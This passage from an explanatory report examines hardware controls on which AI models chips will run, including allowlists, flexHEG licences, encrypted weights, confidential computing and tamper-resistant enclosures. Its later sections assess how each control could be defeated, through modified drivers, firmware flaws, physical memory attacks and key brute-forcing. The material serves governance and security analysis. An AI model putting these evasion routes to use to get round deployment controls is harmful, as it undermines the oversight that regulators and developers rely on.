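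The post also raises the question of how to determine that a model is safe. Before issuing an ordinary certificate, a web authority checks, usually automatically, that the applicant controls the site's address, though a fraudulent site can pass this test. No comparable test exists for model safety. As a substitute, the author proposes certifying only that the weights are the ones the developer published, on the assumption that developers build in reasonable safeguards. This would make approval almost free, but it would do nothing about a developer who releases a model with weak safeguards, and it would block every fine-tune.

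The author recognised that this could stop research and harmless tinkering, and suggested limiting the rule to dangerously powerful models.

The web comparison also fails because a GPU would enforce the rule against its owner, while a browser checks certificates to protect its user. The user would normally want the check to succeed and can often click past a warning.

### Who would sign

On the web, any authority that a browser trusts can vouch for any site. If model certificates worked the same way, a developer could go to the most lenient authority, and each government could approve its own companies' models. Requiring signatures from several authorities would prevent this but cause other problems.

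Aarne and Petrie compare unanimous and majority approval for changes to flexHEG rules. If every approver must sign, nobody can introduce a restriction for political reasons, but the most risk-tolerant approver in effect sets the policy. If a model allowlist also required unanimous approval, the most cautious or most hostile government could keep a rival's models off everyone's chips. Under majority voting, Aarne and Petrie warn, states could collude to throttle a type of model used mainly by one country. This matters in practice because Chinese models account for 41% of Hugging Face downloads (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*), while American companies design most of the chips.

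Governments would also disagree about what to test for. Aarne and Petrie note that people disagree within countries as well as between them about some ideas of safety, such as whether a model is biased or spreads misinformation. They focus on loss of control over powerful AI systems because governments agree more about that. An authority with a narrow remit would have to ignore most of the reasons people give for wanting to ban particular models, but broadening the remit could let it use the list for censorship.

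A government could also ban a model publicly while secretly signing a manifest that lets its own agencies run it. A signature proves that an authority approved something, but Petrie and Aarne note that proving the authority did not sign something would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key. Browsers deal with a similar problem by requiring certificates to appear in public logs, and chips could require the same of manifests.

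In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), the educator and programmer Jeremy Howard argues that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably be ineffective or counterproductive and would concentrate power. He was writing about regulation in general, but a chip that runs only approved models would give the signer more direct power than a licensing law, which people can break and then contest in court.

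Commercial ownership could concentrate that power further. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, and the US Justice Department is asking whether this would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report described in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). In December, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the companies still aimed to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, and that Hugging Face would remain independent and not favour Nvidia's hardware. Although the deal is not about certification, it would give the maker of the chips most people use to run open-weight models ownership of the largest catalogue of those models.

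### Exempting small or weak models

An exemption for small models would greatly reduce the number of checks. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all Hugging Face downloads to date, according to the analysis that baeke.info summarises. Many of these are probably search tools and classifiers that nobody wants to ban. Most models people use as chatbots at home are larger and would still need approval.

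A chip could also measure a model's size if it knew which memory held the weights. But a limit in bytes doesn't set a fixed limit on parameters, because 2 GB holds one billion parameters at 16 bits and four billion at 4 bits. To limit parameters, the chip would also have to work out the number format. Splitting a model into smaller networks would be another way around the limit.

A capability threshold targets the danger more directly, but a chip cannot measure capability. Someone has to test the model first, and the chip then has to recognise it. Someone would also still have to decide whether chips run untested models, which is the choice between a denylist and an allowlist. The forum post's example is ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that need stronger protection against misuse. Anthropic first applied it to a released model in May 2025. 凤凰网 reports that on some benchmarks,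 leading open models get results similar to those of the best closed models two to five months later. If dangerous capabilities spread at a similar rate, the best open models have probably passed that threshold already.

Any fixed threshold will cover more models over time, because developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing. Aarne and Petrie accept this and want governments to renegotiate thresholds regularly. They expect whoever has the most computing power to stay ahead and use the lead to build better defences, so that only the most advanced models need controls. An authority might therefore stop restricting a model that runs at home once stronger models were available, even though the model was as capable as before.

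### What a flexHEG device would always allow

The flexHEG proposal does not include a chip that detects misuse and blocks it, because whether a use is malicious usually depends on what someone does with the result, which the chip cannot see. Aarne and Petrie note that a trusted third party could supply that information but would gain great power over the user. They suggest indirect measures instead. A chip could run only trusted computations, such as particular models with their safeguards switched on. A simple detector on the guarantee processor might also block some kinds of dangerous biological data, which would be a denylist for data.

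Other parts of the design limit an authority's power. Petrie and Aarne imagine a version of the baseline ruleset, which applies when a licence expires, that also slows the chip down. They point out that if the baseline allows too much, the authority loses its influence, and if it allows too little, the owner might as well not have a baseline.

If the baseline allowed any work on a small group of chips, the device would have to confirm that the group was small and had too little outside bandwidth to be part of a larger cluster. A home computer with one graphics card and an ordinary internet connection could meet both conditions. Its owner could then run any model that fits on the card, approved or not. Aarne and Petrie present this as an advantage, because nobody could then censor small models everywhere.

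Larger groups of chips would rely on irrevocably allowed workloads. Authorities would sign a specific workload as safe, such as running one model with certain safeguards, and the device would always accept it, even without a licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest that if authorities signed most popular models, most chips meant for inference could operate without a licence, and only developers would need to apply for one. This allowlist protects the owner, since an authority could not use it to switch off a model that people depend on.

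The drawback, Petrie and colleagues warn, is that nobody could withdraw the approval if the model later proved dangerous. They also say that the power to grant it needs careful thought, because states that could approve their own workloads might undermine international rules. Aarne and Petrie's report describes a related idea, a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. A ratchet would let the authority add models to an allowlist but never remove them. With a denylist, the authority could lift bans but not add any, so the list could never cover a new model.

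Controlled deployment, the last flexHEG variant, attaches the restriction to the model. A developer trains a model on flexHEG devices, whose rules let the weights leave only in encrypted form for other approved devices. Those devices run the model only with the required safeguards. They can also log where they have sent the weights, which would let the developer prove that no copy went elsewhere. The user gets private access to the model but cannot copy it, fine-tune it freely or remove its safeguards. Petrie and colleagues see this as a way to let people in less trusted countries use powerful models. The method requires the developer to keep the weights secret from the start, so it would not apply to open-weight models.

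## Encrypting weights so that only approved chips can run them

A developer can distribute a model's weights in encrypted form, so that only chips that can obtain the decryption key can run the model. Unlike an allowlist, which makes a chip refuse unapproved models, encryption does not require the chip to hold a list or recognise models. FlexHEG's controlled deployment depends on encryption, and parts of the method already work in data centres.

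### From an encrypted file to a running model

The tests in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* combine two commercial protections. Intel's TDX isolates a virtual machine on the CPU, and Nvidia's confidential computing mode does the same for the GPU. A developer could use the pair to control who runs a model:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key and distributes the encrypted file, which anyone may copy.
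2. The user's computer starts the developer's program in the protected virtual machine and switches the GPU to confidential mode.
3. The CPU and GPU each produce an attestation.
4. A key server compares the reports with the values it expects. If they match, it encrypts the key so that only the protected program can read it, and sends it.
5. The program decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link. The GPU keeps them in a region of memory that the rest of the computer cannot read.

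The server has to check the software as well as the chip. If it sent the key to a genuine GPU running the user's own program, that program could save the decrypted weights to disk.

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) explains that Nvidia's GPUs guard the protected region with access controls and do not encrypt it. The weights are therefore unencrypted there while the model runs, and their secrecy depends on the access controls. Nvidia's description of the threats it defends against does not include physical attacks.

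Whoever runs the key server, whether a developer or a regulator, can refuse a particular chip or stop issuing keys, but the user needs a connection each time the protected program restarts. The developer could instead encrypt the key in advance for each approved chip. At roughly 100 bytes per chip, the keys for a million chips would add 100 MB to the download. The model would then run offline, but the developer could no longer withdraw it.

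### Locking a model to one kind of chip

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues tried to restrict models to authorised chips without a key server or special security hardware. The researchers, mostly from Cambridge and Imperial College London, assumed an attacker who has the locked model but no authorised chip. They distinguished soft locks, which make a model slow or inaccurate on other hardware, from hard locks, which make it useless there.

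Their soft locks exploit differences in the number formats that chips handle efficiently. The developer fine-tunes the model to minimise

total loss = loss in the allowed format + λ × (ε − loss in the forbidden format)²,

where the loss measures how wrong the answers are, ε is a deliberately bad target and λ sets how much the second term matters. The researchers used ε = 5. Random guessing among ten categories gives a loss of about 2.3, so the target is worse than guessing.

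One locked image classifier scored 93%, but setting a quarter of its weights to zero cut its accuracy to about 10%, the level of chance. Another scored 90% at 16 bits and 28% after quantisation to 8 bits. A lock meant to allow one 8-bit format and block another failed because it cut accuracy to 47% even in the allowed format.

A lock against quantisation would affect home users most. A developer could in principle publish a 30-billion-parameter model that worked at 16 bits but failed at the 4 bits needed to fit it on a home card. But the study tested quantisation locks only on small image classifiers, and it found several ways round soft locks. Imitating the missing format in software restored the accuracy but ran at about half the speed. Retraining recovered most of the accuracy of some locked models in about five passes through the data, though others never fully recovered. Adding random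 noise to the weights, which takes much less computation, sometimes worked too.

Hard locks scramble the weights with a key derived from the chip's own behaviour. The study considered three sources for the key:

- **Timing.** The program counts the clock cycles a GPU takes to do a long series of additions. The count has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. It was identical on the RTX 2080 Ti and the RTX 8000, which share a chip design, so it identifies a family of cards.
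- **Rounding errors.** The pattern of tiny errors in a long calculation was the same on GPUs of one model running the same software, and different elsewhere. A software update could therefore lock out a legitimate owner.
- **Start-up memory.** Some on-chip memory settles into a pattern peculiar to each chip when it powers on. This gives more than 256 bits and can identify a single device, but a 2025 poster by Clifford and colleagues notes that the firmware support is missing.

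How long a lock lasts depends on the number of bits. Trying every key for their small test model took 0.3 × 2^b seconds of processor time with ordinary encryption, where b is the number of bits. For the timing key that is

0.3 × 2^20 ≈ 315,000 seconds, or 3.6 days.

The researchers also found a way to make wrongly decrypted weights look plausible, so an attacker has to run the model to test each guess. This raised the search time to about 16 days on one processor core, or four hours on a hundred. Each guess would take longer with a larger model, and no search could find a 256-bit key.

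None of this helps if the attacker owns an authorised card and can measure its fingerprint directly, which is normal for home users. Clifford and colleagues do not consider that attacker. They write that none of their locks provides security alone, and they meant the locks to supplement conventional encryption.

Later work has moved towards decrypting weights as close as possible to the circuits that use them. *Tessera* (2026) covers small devices whose CPU and AI processor share memory. Its researchers recovered every weight of three small models on one such device, Nvidia's Jetson AGX Xavier, through an ordinary operating-system interface and without exploiting any flaw. Their design decrypts each piece of the model just before use, directly into the AI processor's internal memory. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 publications on models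 that run on phones and similar devices. About half of the defences aim to prevent model theft, and the review notes that numerous studies have bypassed software and hardware isolation.

### What confidential computing costs

Three recent sets of tests measured how much Nvidia's confidential mode slows a language model. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) used one H100 in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Yin and Wang tested the newer B300 and RTX Pro 6000, and the Blackwell study used B200s.

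| GPU | Work | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Mistral 7B, 10 requests a second | 15% |
| H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17% |
| B300 | Matrix multiplication alone | 0.2% |
| B300 | Serving language models | 13% to 27% |
| RTX Pro 6000 | Serving language models | About 10% |
| One B200 | Serving, standard software | 35% to 39% |
| One B200 | Serving, modified software | Under 1% |
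| Eight B200s | Training | 10% to 13% |

Wang and colleagues report speed losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed. Dividing by the normal speed gives the figures in the table. They also had secure boot switched off, so they measured the slowdown in a configuration they do not claim was fully secure.

In confidential mode, calculations run at almost full speed, but data moves more slowly between the CPU and GPU because every transfer passes through encryption and a staging area. On the B300, a single program's transfer speed to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 GB a second. Software written for ordinary GPUs makes this worse by sending many small transfers and expecting them to overlap, which they cannot do in confidential mode. With the default software, a 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds to load. Yin and Wang rewrote the loader and cut that to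 8.4 seconds.

The same applies while a model runs. In the B200 tests, researchers at the company Confidential.ai ran a simplified language model that launched 181 kernels at every step. A step took 2.6 milliseconds normally and 6.4 in confidential mode. When the program submitted the whole step as one prepared batch, confidential mode also took 2.6 milliseconds. The card in the earlier examples spends about 15 milliseconds on each token, so an extra 3.7 milliseconds would slow it from 67 tokens a second to about 54. Batching would remove almost all of that slowdown. At 11 GB a second, the 15 GB model would load in under a second and a half. Speed is therefore no serious obstacle to running encrypted models at home, if the hardware supports it.

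### Accelerators built to protect weights

Two 2026 proposals ask for hardware that protects weights further than confidential computing does now. One of them, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from March 2026, is for laboratories that expect attacks with budgets of up to $1 billion from the most capable states. It calls for accelerators that cut off the host computer's access to their memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt the results before restoring that access. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking still depend on the CPU's trusted execution environment.

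The draft requires signed code, down to the small programs for individual steps (operators), which would stop someone who controlled the host from loading a kernel that copied the weights out. Signing each operator is not enough, because an attacker could chain approved operators into a sequence that leaks data. The draft suggests either having firmware check that operators run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, or having the laboratory fuse many operators into a few large kernels and verify that no combination of them leaks the weights. The second option does not need the chipmaker's help but makes the software more complicated.

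The organisation that runs the facility decides which code is acceptable, so these signatures protect its models from outsiders. They would restrict a home user only if a chipmaker or government held the signing key, and even then they would control which code could run, not which model.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more radical device called a secure weight module. It would store a model's weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. A trusted execution environment depends on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights if an attacker compromised it. The module would instead have no operating system or driver, only a minimal interface that accepts a prompt and returns an answer. Experts from industry, government and civil society ranked it eighth in importance among the paper's priorities.

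The device would contain an accelerator that can only perform inference. The accelerator's memory would have one section for weights, which accepts data once, and another for prompts, intermediate results and answers. Fixed pathways between the two would prevent the weights from reaching the second section. The accelerator would have a short list of instructions and no general-purpose commands that somebody could use to copy data. Such a simple chip would be easier to verify mathematically than a GPU.

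A tamper-resistant module for model weights would be hard to build because it would need something close to a full GPU, whereas the modules that banks and other companies already use for cryptographic keys contain fairly simple circuits. A model's answers can also leak information about its weights. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning only the most likely tokens, adding noise or watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but they point out that there is no established theory of how much protection these measures give.

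The write-once memory is the feature most relevant to controlling which models people run, because whoever fills it chooses the model for the life of the device. But an owner who could buy an empty module could load any weights.

### Weights fixed in silicon

Taalas's HC1 has Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits, so the choice of model is fixed at the factory. In August 2026 AMD announced that it would buy Taalas, a Toronto startup (Lilly, *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon*, 2026). Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) reports that AMD expected to complete the purchase in the fourth quarter, subject to regulators' approval.

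The appeal is speed. Nexithon Technologies says the HC1 is about 48 times as fast as Nvidia's GPUs and uses about 200 watts. Taalas has claimed 73 times the speed of an H200 at a tenth of the power, according to *失业小哥7000行代码，复刻了AMD重金收购的AI芯片！* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The article says making a chip for another model can take as little as two months. It also describes an unemployed engineer who wrote a 7,000-line program that turns a model into a circuit design, though nobody has yet made a chip from the design.

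A government that wanted people to run only approved models might like chips with a hardwired model, because they have no check to defeat. They would limit someone's choice only if that person had no ordinary GPU or CPU to use instead. If a hardwired model proved dangerous, nobody could withdraw it without collecting the chips. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes, and an owner might be able to do the same on an HC1 with an adapter.

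### A closed group of devices

Under flexHEG's controlled deployment, the approved devices would form a closed group, and weights would never leave it in readable form. The group could span several data centres and include customers' machines. The same rule would cover fine-tuned copies, because they too would exist only inside the group.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists a related mechanism, the "fixed set", which developers could build into flexHEG or pursue separately. It would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a predetermined group of other chips. This would limit cluster size but would not keep a model secret, because the weights could still be transferred out at low speed.

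The SL5 draft would protect weights by physically limiting how fast data can leave the part of a network that holds them. At 1 MB a second, for example, a 600 GB model would take about a week to copy out, which might give guards time to notice. The 15 GB model would take just over four hours, so the method suits only very large models.

A closed group is also more fragile than a licensing system. Someone who wants to use 10,000 unlicensed chips has to defeat the licence check on every one, whereas an attacker who extracts an encrypted model's weights from a single device can then run them on any ungoverned chip and post them online. Petrie and colleagues call their descriptions of such flexHEG rules rough sketches and are not sure that all the rules are feasible or desirable.

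### Secret weights and public ones

Encryption can only protect weights that are still secret. If Meta released an encrypted edition of Llama 3.1 8B for approved chips, people would keep running the ordinary copies they already had. A chip could refuse all unencrypted weights, but users could then encrypt the public ones themselves. To prevent this, the chip would have to accept only files signed by an authority, which is an allowlist. The chip could enforce that allowlist by checking signatures, so encrypting the public weights would add nothing.

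Companies that keep their best models private are the most likely to want encryption. They now mostly run these models on servers they control. With encrypted weights, a bank or government department could run one on its own machines, which would keep its prompts private and the developer's weights secret. Gekker and colleagues also mention national security work and international agreements on how countries may use a model. On small devices the motive is usually commercial. *Tessera* notes that manufacturers increasingly treat a model as something to license per device, and Clifford and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic model that works only on one particular MRI scanner.

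Some developers share their weights with only some users. Meta at first gave researchers access to its LLaMA models only if they accepted its terms, but the weights leaked in 2023. Encryption might have prevented the leak, but researchers could then have used the models only on approved hardware.

Developers who want open weights have little reason to encrypt them, because others could then run or adapt the model only with the developer's permission. Gomes values open-weight models largely because countries without advanced chips can run small versions on the servers they have. A list of approved chips would prevent that. Developers would also lose the work that outsiders do for them. Unsloth, for example, could not have made its popular version of flint from an encrypted file.

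## How hard the checks would be to defeat

Licences, model lists and encrypted weights restrict only the people who cannot get round them. How many people that is depends on two costs. Somebody has to find a workaround once, and somebody then has to apply it to each device. If finding it costs F, applying it costs c per device, and people use it on N devices, then

cost per device = F ÷ N + c.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a workaround costs $1 million to develop. If it is a program that people can download, each additional copy costs almost nothing, so the cost spread over a million users is about $1 each. If every device needs $5,000 of laboratory work, the cost per device never falls below $5,000, however many people want the workaround.

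The table gives a rough assessment of four layers of protection.

| Layer | Access needed | Skill and money needed | What one success opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Normal control of the computer | One good programmer, then almost nothing for everyone else | Every computer that can run the modified driver |
| Firmware | Software access if the code has a flaw, otherwise the card itself | A security specialist, with modest equipment for a physical attack | Every card with the flawed code, or one card for a physical attack |
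| Circuits on the chip | The bare chip | A semiconductor laboratory | One chip, unless the design has a flaw or somebody steals the signing key |
| Sealed enclosure | The sealed device | A specialist team, at an unknown cost | One device, unless a secret inside it also works for others |

### Who might try

Ansari sorts opponents into three tiers. Commercial actors want to avoid licence costs or reporting rules, and mostly look for weak points in firmware or rearrange their work to get past a classifier. Well-resourced groups outside government can also attack hardware with commercially available tools, but only on selected chips. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and edit its circuits. Doing that to thousands of chips would be too expensive even for a state, so Ansari considers a hidden backdoor the more serious threat, because inserting one during design, packaging or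 manufacture would compromise a whole production run.

A private owner doesn't fit any of these tiers. Petrie and Aarne expect that a company trying to cheat would involve only a few trusted employees, because others might report it, and would tamper with no more devices than it could plausibly claim to have lost. A private owner has no employees and doesn't have to account for a graphics card. Most private owners have little technical skill, but they can use whatever a more skilled person publishes.

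The tiers are part of Ansari's review of 20 governance mechanisms, which also grades how close each one is to use:

- **Currently deployable:** a working prototype or a production system exists.
- **Near-term:** the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.
- **Requires R&D:** the idea is plausible but has no working prototype.
- **Speculative:** there is no clear way to build it.

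Some mechanisms get different grades for different versions. The deployable ones include cloud companies' billing records, physical inspections and export controls, none of which limits what a home computer can run. Hardware off-switches require R&D. Ansari based the grades on a personal reading of published work, without surveying experts, and secret or commercial projects may be further ahead.

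According to Ansari, nobody had tested either a flexHEG device or Petrie's embedded off-switch against physical attack by April 2026. Estimates of their strength therefore rest on experience with other devices.

### The driver and the firmware

A check in the driver is the weakest, because the owner controls the operating system and can install a different driver. Monfared and colleagues add that even the H100 keeps no sealed log of its use. Once one person has written a modified driver, everyone else can download it, as happened with Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining. One person can also edit a banned model until a denylist no longer recognises it, then upload the file for others to download.

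Secure boot makes firmware harder to replace. An attacker could get around it by finding a flaw in the signed code, which could then be exploited on every card running that version. The maker could release a fix, but an owner who benefited from the flaw would not install it unless an expiring licence required it.

The other way is to attack the hardware, which has already worked against secure boot on some devices. Petrie and Aarne note that makers can add defences, such as repeating an important check several times. An attacker needs physical access to each card and has to attack them one at a time. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the security features on chips like the H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

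A firmware check would probably stop most home users until someone found a flaw in it. After that, its strength would depend on how quickly the maker could force an update.

### What confidential computing is meant to withstand

Encrypted weights depend on trusted execution environments, as do some schemes for proving which model a chip ran. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Nvidia's version is meant to stop software attacks, attacks on the cryptography, attempts to restore old software or data, and "basic physical attacks", which means tapping connections outside the chip, such as those to the CPU and main memory. It is not meant to stop "sophisticated physical attacks" or attempts to shut the system down.

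Nvidia's protection also relies on a secure virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and those companies exclude more kinds of attack than Nvidia does. According to SecurityWeek, both say their products are not designed to resist attacks that require physical access to the computer. In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three physical attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Together these compromised protected environments on Intel and AMD server processors, and TEE.fail also broke the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs.

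The Battering RAM attack needed a device that cost about $50. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers expected such attacks to come from rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians, law enforcement, or people who tampered with memory modules before delivery. Someone who owns the computer already has the access these attackers would have to obtain.

AMD and Intel did not treat the results as failures of their products. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its response to Battering RAM, states that AMD plans no fix because the attack is out of scope. Four weeks later, AMD gave the same answer to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also kept its earlier position in its own response, *TEE.fail* (2025).

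AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a different flaw that also requires physical access. AMD considers it out of scope too, but released fixes anyway between November 2025 and April 2026. According to a technical paper from Intel (2026), some of its processors can detect when someone has altered data in memory, but this leaves them less able to correct ordinary memory errors. It also does not prevent someone from reading the data.

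Software attacks have been a problem as well. Monfared and colleagues list several practical ones against older Intel and AMD environments, and see a persistent mismatch between the attackers chipmakers plan for and the ones that exist. Even so, Gu and colleagues call Nvidia's GPU version a major step forward, but say that it protects bulk data better than the information surrounding that data, and that its proprietary parts are hard to analyse.

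These limits may be acceptable to a cloud customer, because the cloud company has a reputation to protect and controls who enters the building. They are much more serious if the chip is supposed to restrain its own owner. A forged attestation could also spread the damage beyond one machine by causing a key server to release a model's decryption key to an unprotected computer.

### Circuits on the chip

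Petrie's off-switch is meant to reverse the usual advantage of the attacker, who normally needs to find only one weakness. With thousands of separate security blocks, an attacker would have to disable them without damaging the circuits beside them. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks, the attacker has to disable all of them, and each attempt works 99.9% of the time. If the attempts are independent and one failure ruins the chip, the chance of unlocking it is

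0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about one chip in 22,000. With a single check, the same skill would succeed 999 times out of 1,000.

That calculation applies only to attacks on the blocks one at a time. Petrie also describes several failures that would affect every chip of a design:

- If designers left some calculations outside the control of any block, someone could write software that used only those calculations. Petrie recommends auditing the chip's layout to rule this out.
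- A backdoor added during manufacture would be present throughout the production run. Inspectors could take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips to look for one.
- A thief with the authority's signing key could issue unlimited valid licences. Splitting control of the key among several parties would make theft harder, and giving each batch of chips its own key would limit the damage. With a million chips in 100 batches, one stolen key would still unlock 10,000 chips, the number that Petrie's design is meant to keep out of unauthorised hands.

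Petrie allows about 40,000 transistors for each block, which Ansari thinks is tight once designers add the protections that bank cards and payment terminals need against similar attacks. The blocks are also spread across the chip with no single barrier around them. A guarantee processor in an enclosure would be easier to protect, but it would be a single point of failure. Ansari considers reusing a chip's existing performance counters the cheapest option, but also the weakest against a hostile owner.

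The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project outside government with a budget of $1 billion. If it wanted 10,000 chips, it could spend at most $100,000 on unlocking each one. If unlocking a chip cost $5,000, a figure invented for illustration, the project would spend $50 million, or 5% of its budget. The blocks would therefore have to make each chip very expensive to unlock, and nobody has published an estimate of the actual cost.

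For someone who wants to run one model at home, $5,000 would be more than most graphics cards cost. An on-chip check could therefore stop nearly all home users even if a large project could defeat it, provided that nobody found a flaw that home users could exploit with software.

### Sealed enclosures

The best evidence on enclosures comes from the small security modules that banks and governments use to protect cryptographic keys. FIPS 140, a US government standard, rates these modules on four levels. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, only four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, held the top rating. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM module. The makers publish little about how the protections work, so outsiders cannot easily judge them.

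Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that the cost of defeating each additional one is hard to estimate. This cost matters most for a licensing system, because someone who could open one enclosure for $1 million might not be able to afford to open a thousand. An attacker who wants encrypted weights needs to open only one.

If the secret is poorly chosen, an attacker who breaks one device can bypass the protection on all of them. For example, an enclosure could protect a key that decrypts the chip's firmware, so that opening the enclosure would leave the chip unable to start. But if the firmware were the same on every chip, an attacker would need only one unencrypted copy. Petrie and Aarne point out that a single employee of the chipmaker could leak it.

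### Evidence of tampering and a response to it

Seals and cameras like those used to monitor nuclear material can provide tamper evidence, which relies on someone coming to look. These methods are not perfect, and Petrie and Aarne cite work suggesting that some Cold War seals could be broken. But it would be difficult to tamper with a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed. If an operator had opened 5% of the enclosures and inspectors checked 60 at random, the chance of missing all the opened ones would be about

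0.95^60 ≈ 4.6%.

That assumes inspectors can recognise an opened enclosure when they see one.

Ansari argues that protections used to govern AI hardware need only make cheating cost more than complying for companies and other non-state groups, and leave traces if a state attacks its own chips. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with the consent of the countries concerned. The argument is persuasive for a treaty, because a government that breaks one has a lot to lose from being caught.

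If ten million graphics cards with these controls were in private homes and inspectors made 1,000 visits a year, each card would have a one in 10,000 chance of a visit that year. Inspectors would also need the legal right to enter people's homes, and an owner could claim to have sold the card or thrown it away.

Remote check-ins might replace some visits. For data centres, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send a signal that all is well, so that someone can investigate when the signal stops. But home computers would often miss check-ins because people switch them off, go on holiday or replace a part. If 1% of ten million cards missed a check-in, there would be 100,000 cases to investigate.

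The alternative is a tamper-responsive enclosure, which disables the device when it detects tampering, without anyone needing to be present. Petrie and Aarne recommend several independent sensors, so that an attacker could not defeat the whole system by defeating one. In a home computer, the sensors would have to work for years, including while the computer was unplugged, and distinguish an attack from an owner replacing a worn-out fan.

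Self-destruction is also a weaker deterrent for consumer cards than for data-centre chips. An attacker learning to open an enclosure may lose a card with every failed attempt, but a consumer card might cost $1,000, while a data-centre accelerator costs tens of thousands. Once the method works, the attacker could sell opened cards to people with no technical skill.

### Whether an imperfect barrier is worth having

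Supporters of hardware controls do not claim that they would be unbreakable. Petrie and Aarne want to make circumvention not worthwhile for most people in most circumstances. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations riskier even though verification was imperfect. That precedent is not encouraging, because the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme after joining the convention.

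The argument is strongest where defeating the check takes laboratory work on each device. Few people would pay thousands of dollars to run a banned model on a card that cost less. The barrier would also last, because publishing the method would not give readers the equipment or the skill. But the price could fall. Petrie and Aarne list the success rate, the availability of equipment, and the time and cost of each modification as the factors that decide whether a hardware attack can be repeated on a large scale. All of these tend to improve with practice.

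A check works less well where people can share the workaround as software. It would still stop those who would run a banned model only if it were easy, and some others would worry about malware or losing their warranty. But people who run models at home are already used to downloading special programs and files, including "uncensored" models, so installing a modified driver would be little extra trouble. The chipmaker could respond with a new version, and each round would give the authority some time but inconvenience every owner who had to install the update.

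The value of the barrier also depends on the danger it is meant to reduce. If millions of people might casually use a harmful model, stopping most of them would help even if thousands got through. The barrier would help less against a few skilled people planning a serious cyberattack, because they are the least likely to be stopped and may need only one working device.

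## Whether the checks could reach consumer graphics cards

Aarne and Petrie would leave consumer graphics cards out of their scheme. That is partly a policy judgement, because the cards already contain some of the parts a model check would need, and Nvidia once shipped millions of gamers a card that recognised one kind of work and slowed it down.

### What a gaming card already contains

Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards run firmware that Nvidia has signed. Small controllers called Falcons start and manage the rest of the chip. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, they can run code at three levels of trust. Code at the highest level has access to almost everything on the chip, and the hardware verifies its signature at start-up.

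According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, Nvidia chips up to the Ampere generation, which includes the RTX 30 cards, verify their firmware after every reset. A program stored in the card's read-only memory does this before other controllers load the firmware. In a newer design, also covered in the Linux kernel documentation, a dedicated security processor does the check. The driver sends it the location of the firmware and the signatures. The processor authenticates the firmware and starts it, and the firmware then loads the software that manages the card.

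Nvidia reserves confidential computing for more expensive products. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists the H100, the H200, the B200 and the server edition of the RTX Pro 6000, but no GeForce card. The only CPUs it lists are server processors from Intel and AMD. The GPU's protection relies on the CPU's, so a home user would usually need a different computer as well as a different card. Even Nvidia's small desktop AI machine, the DGX Spark, lacks the feature, according to a reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum.

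Adding the missing feature to consumer cards may not require a new chip. NVIDIA lists GB202 as the chip in the workstation edition of the RTX Pro 6000, and the RTX 5090 gaming card uses it too. The gaming card could therefore already contain the circuits, switched off, although the shared chip design doesn't prove it.

A check on public weights would only have to prevent the owner from changing the checking code, which is what signed firmware is for. It would not need confidential computing, because nothing has to be kept secret from the owner.

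### What an update could add

Petrie and Aarne say a flexHEG system needs general-purpose logic, access to the accelerator's data, accurate timekeeping, a way to stop the accelerator without destroying it, and resistance to attacks that need no physical tampering. Firmware on a gaming card could probably provide the logic, the data access and a way to stop the accelerator. Timekeeping is harder because the owner controls the computer's clock, and resistance to attack would depend on how well Nvidia wrote the firmware.

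The table applies this to the designs from earlier sections. The entries are estimates because nobody has built any of these designs for a gaming card.

| Design | What a gaming card would need |
|---|---|
| Model check in the driver | A driver update |
| Model check in firmware | A firmware update, if the firmware can find the weights in memory |
| Operating licence | A firmware update, if the card has spare secure memory to record used licences |
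| Encrypted weights | Confidential computing on the card, plus a CPU that supports it |
| Thousands of off-switches on the chip | A new chip |
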